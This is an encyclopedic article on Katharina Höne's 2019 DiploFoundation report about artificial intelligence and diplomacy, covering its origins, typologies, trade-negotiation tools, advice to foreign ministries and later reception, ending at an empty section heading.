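# Katharina Höne's 2019 report on artificial intelligence and diplomacy

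## How the report came about and how it mapped the subject, 2017 to January 2019

*Mapping the challenges and opportunities of artificial intelligence for the conduct of diplomacy* is a report on what artificial intelligence (AI) means for the work of diplomats. DiploFoundation, a Swiss-Maltese non-governmental organisation that trains diplomats and other officials, published it in January 2019. The Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs commissioned it through its Policy Planning and Research Unit, and Katharina Höne was the lead author. It addresses foreign ministries.

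Diplomats at the time talked about AI far more than they used it. According to Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence and diplomacy* (2019), an account of a discussion that Höne helped to lead in Geneva, AI still had a limited part in reporting, consular help for citizens abroad, public communication and negotiation, which make up most of diplomats' work. Meanwhile, governments were publishing national AI strategies, the UN Secretary-General had called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and DiploFoundation was quoting Vladimir Putin's prediction that the leader in AI would rule the world.

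Höne came to the subject from international relations. She took a doctorate in international relations theory at Aberystwyth University and a master's degree in diplomatic studies at Leicester. Her profile on the website of ITIF, an American technology think tank, lists the online courses she developed for DiploFoundation on negotiation skills and education diplomacy. The foundation specialises in capacity building, which means training and institutional support that enable officials or countries to deal with a subject themselves.

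### From data to AI

The report uses an organising scheme that predates it and was first applied to data. An article in HuffPost, apparently from 2017 since it responds to an *Economist* briefing of that May, lists three effects of data on diplomacy. Data would help determine a country's position in the world, as access to oil pipelines once had. Negotiators would face new subjects, such as cybersecurity, privacy and digital commerce. Diplomats would also gain new tools, including AI, for tasks such as drafting and reading reports. BIDD's *Big data*, an essay on a Serbian website, credits this framework to Jovan Kurbalija of DiploFoundation.

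On 18 November 2017 DiploFoundation marked its fifteenth anniversary with a conference in Malta, "Emerging technologies: Preparing diplomats for 2030 and beyond". AI was the technology that most interested the organisers. Malta's president, Coleiro Preca (2017), gave machine translation in *Opening Address* as an example of technology that helps build peace, and asked how computer science, linguistics, psychology and philosophy might together serve that end. In a workshop proposal a year later, printed in Internet Governance Forum's *AI and the future of diplomacy* (2018), DiploFoundation traced its three themes for AI to this conference. The themes match the three effects in the *HuffPost* article, so the conference probably contributed the change of subject from data to AI rather than the three-part division.

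Höne was meanwhile leading a study of big data for the same Finnish ministry with her colleague Barbara Rosen Jacobson. DiploFoundation presented the result, *Data Diplomacy: Updating Diplomacy to the Big Data Era*, on 8 February 2018. Two inspectors from the UN's oversight body joined the debate (Joint Inspection Unit, *JIU participation in a debate on data and knowledge management*, 2018). According to the summary in *Data diplomacy report 2018* (2018), the study aimed to find out how foreign ministries could adapt their work, procedures and organisational structures to big data. It covered phone records, web content, satellite images and the ministries' own stores of text. The later AI report had the same client and lead researcher, and addressed much the same question.

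Before publication, Höne and her colleagues tried the scheme on two audiences. The first was in Paris at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy open to governments, companies and civil society. About 70 people attended the DiploFoundation workshop there on 13 November 2018, and the room was too small for everyone who wanted to come. The participants split into three groups. Michael Nelson of the internet company Cloudflare led the group on AI as a topic of negotiation, the Brazilian academic Claudio Lucena led the one on geopolitics, and Höne led the one on tools for diplomats. The second audience was at a discussion in Geneva on 3 December, a date that BIDD's *Artificial intelligence and diplomacy* (2018) confirms.

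DiploFoundation launched the report on 28 January 2019, at an event for more than 150 people that it held with the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Sini Paukkunen, who headed the unit that commissioned the report, told the audience that the relationship between AI and diplomacy deserved more resources (Höne and Chivot, 2019, *Event Recap*).

Höne wrote the report's conclusion and chapter 1, which introduces AI and the typologies. She also led the work on chapter 2, about national AI strategies, and chapter 3, about AI as a tool. The Diplo Data Team wrote section 3.2, and Lee Hibbard and Marília Maciel wrote chapter 4, on human rights.

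### What counted as AI

Höne called AI an umbrella term and a moving target. The term covers machine translation, speech recognition, image analysis and many other technologies that have little in common as engineering, and people tend to stop calling a technique AI once it becomes routine. At the Paris workshop, Nelson had told participants that "artificial intelligence" had at least 37 definitions and promised not to use the phrase again, preferring "machine learning". Later in the session, according to the Internet Governance Forum's transcript, a participant complained that AI had become overhyped and that nobody could explain it.

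Machine learning was the most important part of the field for the report. Programmers give a machine-learning system many examples of a task instead of writing out its rules. The system adjusts its internal settings until its output fits the examples, then applies those settings to new cases. A translation system, for example, needs a great many sentences paired with their translations. Machine learning therefore depends on big data, which closely ties this report to the one before it. This dependence is also a weakness. At the launch, Michael Street, NATO's head of innovation and data science, warned of "data poisoning", in which an adversary who knows which source an organisation consults before making a decision can tamper with that source.

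Every AI system that existed in 2018 was what Höne called specialised, meaning that it was built for one task and had little useful ability at others. A program that translated treaties could not also plan a negotiation. She used the term "generalised AI" for general AI, a system able to handle many kinds of task, and did not expect it soon. This was a common view. Jorge Cancio, the Swiss official who moderated the Paris workshop, put general AI some decades away, and Lucena set it aside as outside his group's interest.

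If every system does one thing, a foreign ministry has to break its work into tasks and ask, for each one, whether a suitable system exists or is worth building. Höne framed the choice this way in Paris, where she asked whether diplomats should start from what is technically possible or from the problems they face. She then divided the possible uses into speaking, writing and research.

The premise also makes it easier to accept her reassurance that "diplomacy is here to stay", a line from the report's introduction that the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *AI's Diplomacy Disruption* (2019) quotes. But the reason she gave was that countries take very different approaches to AI, so somebody has to build understanding between them, and the technology therefore makes diplomacy more necessary. That argument soundly establishes a need for diplomacy, but it leaves open how much of the work people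 will have to do themselves.

### Topic, tool and environment

The report's main typology treats AI as a topic diplomats negotiate about, a tool they work with, and part of their environment when it changes the balance of power around them. In an interview with CEBRI-Journal, *I would hope that the future of digital diplomacy is less naïve* (2023), Höne credited the typology to Kurbalija and gave examples of each part. Governments' talks on lethal autonomous weapons are an example of AI as a topic. Tools include chatbots that answer citizens' consular questions and software that analyses satellite images during a humanitarian crisis. Changes in the environment include the rivalry between the United States and China over AI and a widening gap between countries that can afford the technology and those that cannot.

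The categories of environment, tool and topic overlapped in workshop discussions. In Paris, Höne's group had thirty minutes to discuss AI as a tool. It covered translation, speech-writing and the preparation of trade talks, but its rapporteurs also reported a debate on autonomous weapons and disarmament, which is a topic for negotiation. In Geneva, the group discussing AI's implications for diplomacy and liberal democracies touched on all three categories. It began with the spread of Chinese surveillance methods to other countries (environment), noted that AI might also help to identify human rights violations (tool), and later turned to the need to reaffirm existing human rights law (topic).

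The overlap arises partly because the same software can fit all three categories. Software that reads satellite images is a tool when it is used to direct aid after an earthquake. Governments may also negotiate over its use in choosing military targets. And a state that owns it knows things about its neighbours that they may not know about themselves, which alters the balance between them. At the launch, Richard Stirling of the consultancy Oxford Insights described AI as an amplifier of power that could entrench the imbalance between countries that produce it and countries that only consume it. On that view, the environment changes largely because some states have better tools.

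So the typology works better as questions to ask about any one system than as a way of sorting systems. Höne came close to this position in the 2023 interview, when she recommended the typology to practitioners and scholars as a first orientation, then added that the categories "are very much related in practice".

### Diplomacy for AI, AI for diplomacy, AI in diplomacy

Another typology in the report borrows the terms of science diplomacy, replacing "science" with "AI". Science diplomacy covers scientific advice in foreign policy (science in diplomacy), diplomacy to support science (diplomacy for science) and scientific co-operation meant to improve relations between states (science for diplomacy).

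On this model, Canada and France were practising diplomacy for AI in June 2018, when they issued a joint statement on AI and began to plan an international body to share research results. AI for diplomacy can be a misleading name, since it sounds like software for embassies. It would include a joint research programme between two countries on poor terms, valuable partly because it keeps their officials and scientists in contact. AI in diplomacy corresponds to scientific advice, and would include a delegation relying on AI specialists, or on an AI system's analysis, to decide its position.

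The two typologies only partly match. "Diplomacy for AI" falls under "topic", and "AI in diplomacy" is close to "tool". But co-operation on AI to improve relations has no obvious place among "topic", "tool" and "environment". The typology borrowed from science diplomacy, meanwhile, leaves out the balance of power, which matters because many governments in 2018 saw AI chiefly as a contest. Its terms do usefully draw attention to what states might gain from working together.

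### National strategies and a panel for AI

Chapter 2 compares national AI strategies, especially how they treat data, and collects the reasons states gave for co-operating. Lucena told the Paris workshop that governments had started writing such strategies systematically only in the previous two years, and that many were still drafts.

Data is a sensible point of comparison because a country's rules on who may hold and share it affect what its companies can build, and affect other countries too. In Paris, Nelson described the worry that the American and Chinese companies with the most data would also end up with the best algorithms. Participants from Amsterdam proposed a data exchange modelled on a stock exchange, so that airlines, for example, could learn more from pooled flight records than from analysing only their own. Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher on international security, warned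 at the launch that some countries might use privacy as an excuse to withhold data and keep a competitive advantage.

The strategies were mostly about national economic gain, so the case for co-operation had to be made. The Geneva group had criticised them for this focus and asked for more international work. In the report's introduction, Höne named shared understandings, peaceful use of the technology, scientific co-operation and ethical questions among the matters that call for it. Verbruggen said that AI is not a zero-sum game, least of all in its commercial uses, and that talk of an "AI arms race" could bring one about. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a think tank, thought that co-operation among governments was failing and that companies, universities and civil society would have to share the task.

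The report also discussed a proposal by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, for an international scientific panel on AI. It would be modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published climate research for governments. In early December 2018 Canada and France announced plans for such a body. United Nations University's *AI global governance why we need intergovernmental panel artificial intelligence* supports the comparison with climate, arguing that AI is also a complex system with uncertain consequences and that negotiators need agreed facts against which to measure progress. Chivot, of the Center for Data Innovation, argued in *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI” Will Only Set Back Global* that the plan would harm the co-operation it was meant to help. Chivot moderated a panel at the launch of Höne's report in January 2019.

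The plan led to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, whose fifteen founding members Macron thanked in 2020 (*Remarks Emmanuel Macron*). The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is closer to the original idea. The General Assembly established the 40-member panel in August 2025, and it issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Unlike the IPCC, whose summaries are approved by governments, the panel does not need UN approval for its findings, according to the notes to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

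### Human rights

In chapter 4, Hibbard and Maciel discuss AI's effects on privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. The debates around the report show how each problem arises. Nelson pointed out in Paris that a machine learning system can violate people's privacy by inferring from other data what they never disclosed. His group cited discrimination in school admissions, which Digital Watch's *AI and the future of diplomacy* (2018) attributes to incomplete data sets. Freedom of expression is at stake when governments or companies use machine learning to separate legal from illegal content online, because errors can remove lawful speech or leave unlawful material in place.

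Choosing human rights rather than ethics as the framework meant taking a side in a current dispute. Companies and governments were then producing many lists of ethical principles for AI. At the launch, Brian Parai of Canada's foreign ministry argued for human rights on the grounds that states have already agreed on them, they are clearly defined, and officials can measure whether a government respects them. The participants in Geneva had argued earlier that companies favoured general ethical values because existing human rights provisions would limit what they could do. The rights framework is also practical for diplomats, who can start from treaties their governments have already signed. It is less helpful where those treaties give no clear answer, such as on how much control a person must keep over a decision when a machine recommends it. The Geneva group ended its discussion on that question,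 and some participants wondered whether meaningful human control was an illusion.

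## AI as a tool for diplomats and the advice to foreign ministries

Diplomats work mostly with text. They read and write treaties, resolutions, speeches, briefing notes and reports to headquarters, and they spend much of a negotiation arguing over wording. Höne and her colleagues therefore saw particular promise in natural language processing, the use of computers to analyse and produce human language. They expected it to reduce the time diplomats spend reading and searching before a decision, leaving more for work that needs human judgement.

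Whether diplomats get that time depends on their managers. A ministry that halves the hours needed for a briefing note can give the saved hours back to its staff, but it can also cut posts or ask for twice as many notes.

The report distinguishes three kinds of AI by how much of a task the software takes over. Assisted intelligence helps people with work they already do. A diplomat who reads French slowly, for example, might start from a machine translation of a French draft resolution and correct it. Augmented intelligence lets people do what they otherwise could not, such as comparing one clause across several hundred treaties the night before a meeting. Automated intelligence performs the whole task, as when a chatbot tells a citizen which documents a passport renewal requires without an official reading the exchange.

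Höne and her team in Geneva saw the most promise for diplomacy in using AI for assistance and augmentation. Consular work is the most likely area for automation because many requests are similar. Arnaud Gaspart, an analyst at Belgium's foreign ministry, said his ministry was already working with AI tools, including consular chatbots. But Höne's team thought many people would still want to deal with a human official, though perhaps fewer in a generation used to messaging apps.

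Digital Watch reported that the same group thought AI more useful for analysing past negotiations than for predicting the outcome of current ones. This was partly because negotiators use constructive ambiguity, wording that each side can read in its own way, and partly because they do not always act rationally. Gaspart added that switching off the phone can be the best way to make progress once the talks begin.

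### The Cognitive Trade Advisor

The Cognitive Trade Advisor, a prototype from 2018, shows what this kind of help involved before large language models. The Brazilian branch of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a global business organisation, developed it with IBM using the company's Watson software. In a statement for the launch at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 2 October 2018, the ICC said the tool originated in trade talks between Canada and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc (ICC, 2018).

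The tool dealt with rules of origin, the criteria that determine which country a product comes from. These rules matter because a trade agreement lowers tariffs only for goods that originate in its member countries. Suppose a factory in Brazil assembles a bicycle from a Taiwanese frame and Japanese gears. One agreement might treat the bicycle as Brazilian if at least 40% of its value was added in Brazil. Another might require only that the finished bicycle fall under a different customs heading from the imported parts. Negotiators often set these rules product by product, so a country with several trade agreements may have accepted different rules for the same bicycle.

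To train the software, two diplomats annotated about 700 pages of trade agreements that Canada and Mercosur had signed with other partners. Annotators label passages of a text, for example as the name of a product, a threshold or an exception. The software learns from these examples how to label other pages.

A negotiator could ask an assistant called "Adam" questions in ordinary language, such as which rule of origin applied to a certain product. The tool also grouped the rules into families and showed which ones an agreement used for a given industry. Its most valuable function was probably to show what the other side had accepted before. A Brazilian negotiator who knew that Canada had already agreed to a lenient rule for bicycles with another partner would have a good argument for the same rule.

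The original ambition was much wider than the prototype. In slides for a UN conference on e-commerce in April 2018, Petrus (2018), the executive director of ICC Brazil, listed many questions that negotiators face, including which products to cover, which tariffs to apply, how fast to reduce them and which shipping routes were best. The prototype took on one item from the list, rules of origin, which negotiators can largely work out by reading. The best schedule for cutting tariffs depends on trade forecasts and a government's goals, which annotated treaties don't contain.

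Even subjects that do depend on reading would have needed new work. Labels for product thresholds and exceptions are of little use for finding commitments on fishing subsidies or data transfers, so diplomats would have had to annotate another set of texts for each subject. This is a practical drawback of specialised AI, because the tool was supposed to save experts time and every extension required more of it.

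The tool's makers hoped above all to help small delegations. ICC Brazil brought in UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, because it knew the difficulties developing countries face in trade talks. At the launch session, described in Digital Watch's *Shaping an intelligent tech and trade initiative* (2018), UNCTAD's Bonapas Onguglo pointed out that an agreement can exceed a thousand pages and that a country loses knowledge of past talks when its negotiators move on. Daniel Feffer, chairman of ICC Brazil, said the tool would let negotiators spend less time on research and more on building agreements.

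Feffer called this "augmented intelligence", although the report's term for saving time on existing work is assistance. The right label depends on who is using the tool. For a large delegation that can assign someone to read the 700 pages, the software only saves time, but a small delegation may have nobody to read them. Andrew-Tony Camilleri, a Maltese official in Brussels, said that one person in Malta's foreign affairs department examined the European Commission's proposals, compared with two or three in other countries.

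A tool that helps small delegations may not close the gap between them and large ones, which can use it too and have more people to act on the results. Julia Seiermann of UNCTAD warned at the session that technology could worsen existing inequalities, and said that everyone would need access to both the software and the data. Audience members asked who owned the data, whether the source code was public and whether negotiators could trust an algorithm's answers, but Digital Watch recorded no replies.

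In 2019 the Cognitive Trade Advisor won an ICC prize for the best initiative by a national committee, against 25 other entries. Roberto Azevêdo, then head of the WTO, said that it "could provide invaluable support to negotiators", and Petrus hoped that it would prove useful (ICC, 2019). In *Leveraging AI to Enhance Trade Negotiations at the WTO*, Zhuawu (2025) presented the tool as an example for developing countries, but relied on sources from 2018 and wrote that AI had "not yet been incorporated into WTO negotiations". There seems to be no public record of any delegation using the tool in actual talks.

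The UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific, ESCAP, launched a less ambitious project in 2018, the same year as the ICC prototype, and it has lasted longer. The Trade Intelligence and Negotiation Adviser (TINA) is an online platform that processes trade data for negotiators. In March 2025, ESCAP and its African counterpart announced that they would expand it, with a strong focus on both regions (ECA 2025). TINA has had a public body to maintain it from the start, which may matter more to a small delegation than having an assistant that can answer ordinary questions.

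### Monitoring crises

The British and German foreign ministries used software to analyse daily news and public data about possible crises. Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office had an Open Source Unit, which combined data science, behavioural science and analysis of publicly available information. Its head, Graham Nelson, described its work in October 2018 on a panel that Höne introduced. One of its tools collected articles from news websites, picked out their main themes and displayed them on a map in an app for staff responding to a crisis. Another mapped online media coverage of Brexit by content, theme and mood (Digital Watch's *Data and diplomats* (2018)).

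Germany's foreign ministry had a system called PREVIEW ("Prediction, Visualisation, Early Warning"). It combined public data on politics, economies and conflicts to help officials notice a developing crisis early.

Both are examples of augmented intelligence, since no crisis team could read that much material in time. Early warning is harder than summarising the news. Maria Fasli, a data scientist at the University of Essex, told the same panel that analysis can describe what happened, explain why, predict what comes next or recommend what to do. She cautioned that the tools for prediction and recommendation were still at an early stage. A summary of today's news is also easier to check, because an official can open the articles behind it. But a crisis in a country with few news websites will barely show on the map.

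### Obtaining a treaty-search tool

Few ministries could build such systems themselves, so the report sets out five steps for obtaining software: determine needs, describe the project, research, negotiate and implement. A small ministry with three trade officials, for example, might follow these steps to obtain a tool for searching its treaties.

The officials start with their needs by finding out where they lose time. They might discover that each new colleague spends weeks working out what earlier ones agreed on fisheries. They might also find that half the treaties exist only as scanned images, in which case the ministry needs a proper archive before AI. Kurbalija gave similar advice at the launch, urging diplomats to begin with simple applications. He gave the example of governments trading support for each other's candidates for UN posts, a practice that still lacked a good database.

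Next, the ministry writes a project description, which should state which treaties the tool must cover, in which languages, who will use it and what they will ask. The officials could also write fifty questions whose answers they already know, and later use them to test any product. Without such a test, a supplier can meet the contract with a tool that finds the wrong clauses. Sandra Rios raised a related concern at the WTO session, saying that the benefits and intended scope of the Cognitive Trade Advisor needed to be clear.

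The ministry would research existing products before discussing price, because a free one may already do part of the job. Today it would find Legal TINA, an extension of TINA for the legal text of trade agreements. According to ESCAP's *Legal TINA Resources*, it takes users through questions on specific trade issues and helps them narrow down the wording of a provision. The ministry would also find the Rules of Origin Facilitator, a free searchable database that the ITC, a trade agency of the UN and the WTO, launched with the World Customs Organization in 2018. The database is meant for small businesses, but officials can use it too. Neither tool would cover the ministry's extradition treaties or its internal notes on past talks, so the ministry could limit its own project to those.

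The main question in the negotiation is then whether the ministry will buy a service or form a partnership. With a service, a company supplies a finished product and maintains it for a fee. The ministry needs little technical skill, but it has limited influence over the design and is vulnerable if the company raises its prices or goes out of business. In a partnership, the ministry contributes documents and expert knowledge while a company or university contributes engineers. This arrangement suits a tool that nobody sells yet, and the ministry's staff learn from building it.

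ICC Brazil led the Cognitive Trade Advisor project, IBM contributed the software and diplomats did the annotation. UNCTAD's *Deal To Harness International Trade Technology* describes the memorandum of understanding through which the UN body joined, which also covered training. The ministry in the example could hardly spare one of its three officials for months of annotation, so buying a tool is probably the better choice unless several small states share the work. Ana Lizano, a Costa Rican negotiator, proposed something similar to this sharing at the WTO session, asking for tools that countries design together and make available to the wider membership.

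Under either arrangement, the ministry should use the contract to settle the audience's questions from that session about who owns the annotated treaties, whether the supplier may use them to train products for other customers, and whether the ministry can take its data elsewhere. Confidential notes need stricter terms than published treaties. Zhuawu points out that most WTO negotiating documents are restricted, and that relying on outside expertise can reduce a country's autonomy in negotiations.

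During implementation, the officials install the software, run their fifty questions, correct what they can, learn where the tool makes mistakes and appoint someone to add each new treaty. Camilleri hoped that AI would preserve a ministry's memory as diplomats change posts, but a treaty database does so only if every successor keeps it up to date. If the one official who understands the tool leaves for an embassy without training a replacement, the project can fail even though the software works. The known history of the Cognitive Trade Advisor ends before implementation.

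### Indicators, skills and organisation

Höne's broader advice was that a foreign ministry should develop indicators of its own efforts on AI, give every diplomat a basic understanding of the subject, set up a small unit that works across departments, and appoint "AI champions" within each department to encourage the use of AI. The introduction mentions four recommendations, while the executive summary has three steps, the third in two parts. These counts agree if the unit and the champions, both changes to the ministry's organisation, form the third step.

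Höne and Chivot call the measures "input indicators". An input indicator records what an organisation puts into a task, such as its budget, the number of staff it trains or the pilot projects it starts. Inputs are a sensible starting point because a ministry controls them, whereas the result of a negotiation has many causes. Also, in early 2019 most ministries had few AI projects whose results they could measure.

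But a project can score well on such indicators without achieving anything. The Cognitive Trade Advisor would have scored very well because it had a major technology company as a partner, a working prototype, a launch at the WTO and a prize, but none of this shows whether it helped a negotiator. The ministry with the treaty-search tool could also measure how long officials take to find a clause with and without the tool, and how many of the fifty test questions it answers correctly. These two simple measures would show whether the software is worth paying for, though not whether the country gets better treaties.

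On the October 2018 panel, Höne said that training diplomats and policymakers deserved as much attention as training statisticians. Most diplomats will never build a machine-learning system, but they may have to judge a supplier's promises or decide how far to trust an analysis. For the same reason, Fasli wanted policymakers to know the limits of each type of analysis. She also said that no one person has all the necessary skills, so organisations need teams that combine technical knowledge with communication, negotiation and the ability to question the data.

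It is less certain how diplomats can best acquire a basic understanding of AI. American practitioners interviewed for The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the magazine of the US diplomats' association, had learned to use AI from one another rather than from training courses. This suggests that the champions, who can show colleagues in person how to do something, are a better choice than a general course.

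The unit was to be "small and agile", with the freedom to experiment. Keeping it outside the normal hierarchy makes sense, since a department with daily deadlines has little reason to try a tool that may fail. Britain's Open Source Unit was a working example, although it had grown from 10 to 20 people in a little over two years.

Philippe Lorenz, who led work on AI and foreign policy at the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, objected at the launch that one small unit could not deal with everything related to AI. He regarded AI as a general-purpose technology, so he thought ministries would have to reorganise, take more risks and be more ambitious. They would also need people whom usual public-sector recruitment was unlikely to reach.

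The objection would be decisive against the unit alone, but Höne also recommended training for all and a champion in each department to spread knowledge well beyond it, and she offered her suggestions as first steps. These measures address only part of what Lorenz said. A champion who finds that a consular department needs new software may have no budget to buy it and no authority to change how colleagues work. Champions are also likely to be diplomats with other duties, who will move to another post in a few years. A short course does not turn a diplomat into a data scientist, so the ministry still has to compete with private employers for specialists.

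Later American advice goes further in Lorenz's direction. The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025) recommends a secure AI system for the whole State Department and investment in its staff's understanding of AI. A ministry that large can do both. But in the ministry with three trade officials, the unit and the champion might well be the same person, and a shared service such as TINA may help it more than any reorganisation.

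## Reception and use, 2019 to 2023

Höne presented the report in Brussels on 28 January 2019 to diplomats, EU officials, researchers and journalists. ITIF's *The Impact of AI on Diplomacy and International Relations* (2019) lists a 45-minute slot for her presentation and questions, followed by three panels. Sini Paukkunen, who opened the event for the Finnish ministry, linked the subject to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and stressed that AI should leave nobody behind. Audience members shared that concern and asked how to train officials in countries at risk of falling behind. They also raised regulation and the danger of an arms race.

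The speakers differed on whether AI would help small states. Camilleri, whose ministry in Malta had only one official to examine EU proposals, called AI an equaliser between small and large states. Stirling accepted that it might bring more balance, but saw a risk that it would entrench the advantage of countries that produce the technology. Both could be right, since Malta has a seat in EU negotiations whatever its size, and software that reads proposals would help its one official use that seat better. But Malta would probably buy the software from a company in a larger country, so the countries that produce the technology would keep their advantage.

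Verbruggen expected no major shift in the balance of power and pointed to remaining obstacles to military AI. She worried about talk of an arms race, and also that rivalry between states was speeding up military development while thinking about security and appropriate use lagged behind. Street, of NATO, expected AI to speed up military decisions. He wanted commanders to be able to question the reasons behind a machine's recommendation, since a mathematical analysis may leave out something important.

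Gaspart was more cautious than Lorenz, who wanted ministries to take more risks. Gaspart said diplomacy does not work by the internet industry's motto "move fast and break things". He thought AI could analyse language and gather material before a meeting, but could not replace people in the negotiating room, where soft skills would still matter most. The two disagree less if a ministry takes its risks where mistakes are easy to correct. It can correct a chatbot's mistake about passport fees the same day, but it may lose the other side's trust if it makes a mistake in a negotiation.

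Höne, the report's lead author, and Chivot, who moderated one of the panels, wrote the published account of the launch. They included Lorenz's criticism of the proposed AI unit, but no reply from Höne and no commitment from Paukkunen to carry out the recommendations. They did not mention whether the Finnish ministry later adopted indicators, trained its staff or set up a unit, and neither did Höne in her 2023 interview. The report's effect on the ministry that commissioned it is therefore unknown.

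### Notices and Bjola's two papers

The first notices of the report were short. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy recommended it after Diplocamp, an informal conference on digital diplomacy that the Dutch foreign ministry hosted at its embassy in Brussels in February 2019. The center, the event's academic partner, described the report as a first attempt to answer the conference's main question, how AI would change diplomatic practice. The Living Library, a website about innovation in governance, reprinted part of the report's summary without comment in an entry titled *Mapping the challenges and opportunities of artificial intelligence*.

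Corneliu Bjola, who headed a research group on digital diplomacy at Oxford, cited Höne's report once in *Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a paper for the Elcano Royal Institute in Madrid. He took from it the complaint that discussions of AI and foreign policy often lack clear terms, and the division into topic, tool and environment as a remedy. He summarised each part briefly and then wrote almost entirely about tools.

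Bjola's main addition was to ask what kind of decision a diplomat has to make. A structured decision recurs often and follows stable rules, as in most consular work. A semi-structured decision follows a plan only in part, as in a crisis, when events depart from what the ministry prepared for. The report had divided AI by how much of a task the software takes over. Bjola's distinction helps explain why software can take over more of some tasks than others.

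Bjola illustrated the first kind with an imaginary consulate that faces uneven demand for visas and emergency passports. An AI system analyses five years of applications and predicts that demand will peak in May, August and December. The December prediction proves wrong, the system adjusts its forecast using the new data, and the ministry then introduces it at other consulates. The example is plausible because the error does little harm and is soon visible. In a crisis, however, officials may have to act before they can tell whether a prediction was right, and Bjola insisted that people must keep control there.

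Bjola also discussed the Cognitive Trade Advisor, the prototype for trade negotiators that IBM helped to build. He cited an IBM blog post for it rather than DiploFoundation's report.

In *Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a longer working paper for the Emirates Diplomatic Academy, Bjola (2020) repeated the summary of the typology and then objected to the typology itself. He defined foreign policy as the strategy a state chooses, and diplomacy as the representation, communication and negotiation through which the state carries it out. He argued that, on these definitions, only AI as a tool belongs to diplomacy, while the other two parts concern foreign policy.

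This point is fair about the environment, since how to respond to a rival's AI programme is largely a question of strategy, but it is less convincing about topics. A government's position on autonomous weapons is foreign policy, but negotiating a treaty on them is diplomacy by Bjola's own definition, and the negotiators need to understand the subject.

Bjola discussed the DiploFoundation report alongside two others, one from the Center for a New American Security and one that Lorenz co-wrote for Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. He then called existing research promising but "rather limited in its practical vision and analytical depth". To go further, he looked for "entry points", the conditions under which a ministry is likely to adopt AI. He asked how routine the decisions are, what kind of analysis they need, and whether the system would work with its users or compete with them.

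For the second question he used the same four types of analysis as Maria Fasli had in October 2018, from describing events to recommending action, but he credited them to the consultancy Gartner. He then judged AI's potential in four areas of diplomatic work:

| Area | What AI could contribute | Main difficulty | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consular services | Forecasting demand and handling routine requests | Emergencies do not follow the routine | Strong |
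| Crisis management | Making sense of events and spotting trends | Plans rarely fit events, and officials must answer for decisions | Medium |
| Public diplomacy | Finding out what interests a foreign public and comparing campaigns | Software may gradually replace the staff who use it | Medium |
| International negotiations | Retrieving and comparing technical information | The facts themselves may be in dispute, as in climate talks | Strong |

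The strong rating for negotiations is the most doubtful. Bjola reasoned that most decisions in this area rely on established procedures, and his main example was again the Cognitive Trade Advisor. That reasoning suits rules of origin, which negotiators can look up in earlier agreements, but not the climate talks he named as an exception. The Cognitive Trade Advisor was also a prototype with no known record of use in actual talks.

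Bjola's "exit points" are reasons for a ministry to postpone AI or give it up. They usefully complement Höne's advice, which was for ministries that wanted to take their first steps with it. One exit point is cost, which may deter the foreign services of small countries until they see a clear return. Another is loss of confidence, because interest in AI had collapsed before when its results disappointed. Governments might also restrict civilian AI if military competition intensified, or decide that they could not hold anyone accountable for decisions made with it.

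Bjola's most original reason was surveillance. If a ministry could use AI to monitor its own diplomats constantly, they would be more exposed to political pressure. If host countries could use it to watch embassies just as closely, diplomats would trust each other less. Bjola thought diplomats might then try to contain the technology or even sabotage it. A ministry that followed the report's input indicators and counted only its training courses and pilot projects might not notice such resistance.

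### Later citations

Stanzel and Voelsen (2022) cited Höne's report only in passing in *Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the German research institute SWP. An endnote refers readers to the report and to Bjola for uses of AI in negotiations. The study uses a different framework, analysing negotiations by the power of the states involved, their strategies and the personalities of the negotiators.

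The study is still relevant to the report's claims because it tested a tool. Stanzel and Voelsen worked with Germany's foreign ministry to build a model that predicts which states will change their votes on recurring UN resolutions. They trained it on past votes and on country data such as type of government and membership of international organisations, and checked it against the vote on a cybercrime resolution that Russia introduced in November 2019.

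The model listed 37 states as likely to change their vote. The researchers removed the United States, Canada and South Korea, which anyone familiar with the dispute would have known were implausible. Of the remaining 34 states, 21 did change their vote. Another 19 changed without appearing on the list, so the model missed nearly half of the 40 states that changed. Still, a diplomat lobbying from the list would have picked a changing state about three times as often as one choosing at random from the UN's 193 members.

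Stanzel and Voelsen considered the forecasts promising but not yet good enough. Their result gives some support to the view of participants in the Geneva discussion of December 2018, who expected AI to be better at analysing past negotiations than at predicting current ones. Stanzel and Voelsen also found no reliable sign that any government was systematically using AI in negotiations, three years after Höne's report had recommended that ministries start experimenting.

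Bano, Chaudhri and Zowghi (2023), in *The Role of Generative AI in Global Diplomatic Practices*, reviewed 230 articles on digital technology, AI and diplomacy. Their reference list includes the SWP study but not Höne or the DiploFoundation report. The omission suggests that the report had not become a standard academic reference, but is weak evidence about readership in foreign ministries, for which Höne wrote it. The reviewers searched Google Scholar and Scopus, a database of academic publications, where a report from a training organisation is easy to miss.

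A bachelor's thesis at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, *AI at the crossroads of diplomacy* (Pajares Sangay, 2024), made much fuller use of the typology. It sorted about 90 peer-reviewed articles by whether they mainly treated AI as a topic, a tool or a geopolitical factor, and added a fourth category for ethics, privacy and human rights, which do not fit neatly into any one of the others. About 40% of the articles were mainly about geopolitics, 28% about governance and only 18% about tools. Academics therefore concentrated on the parts of the subject that Bjola had assigned to foreign policy.

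The thesis also shows how the typology reached new readers through Bjola. Pajares Sangay credits the typology jointly to DiploFoundation and the Elcano Royal Institute, but cites only Bjola for the idea that AI shapes the environment of diplomacy. Bjola had credited that idea to the report. The typology in the report came from Kurbalija, who introduced it.

### Höne's later work

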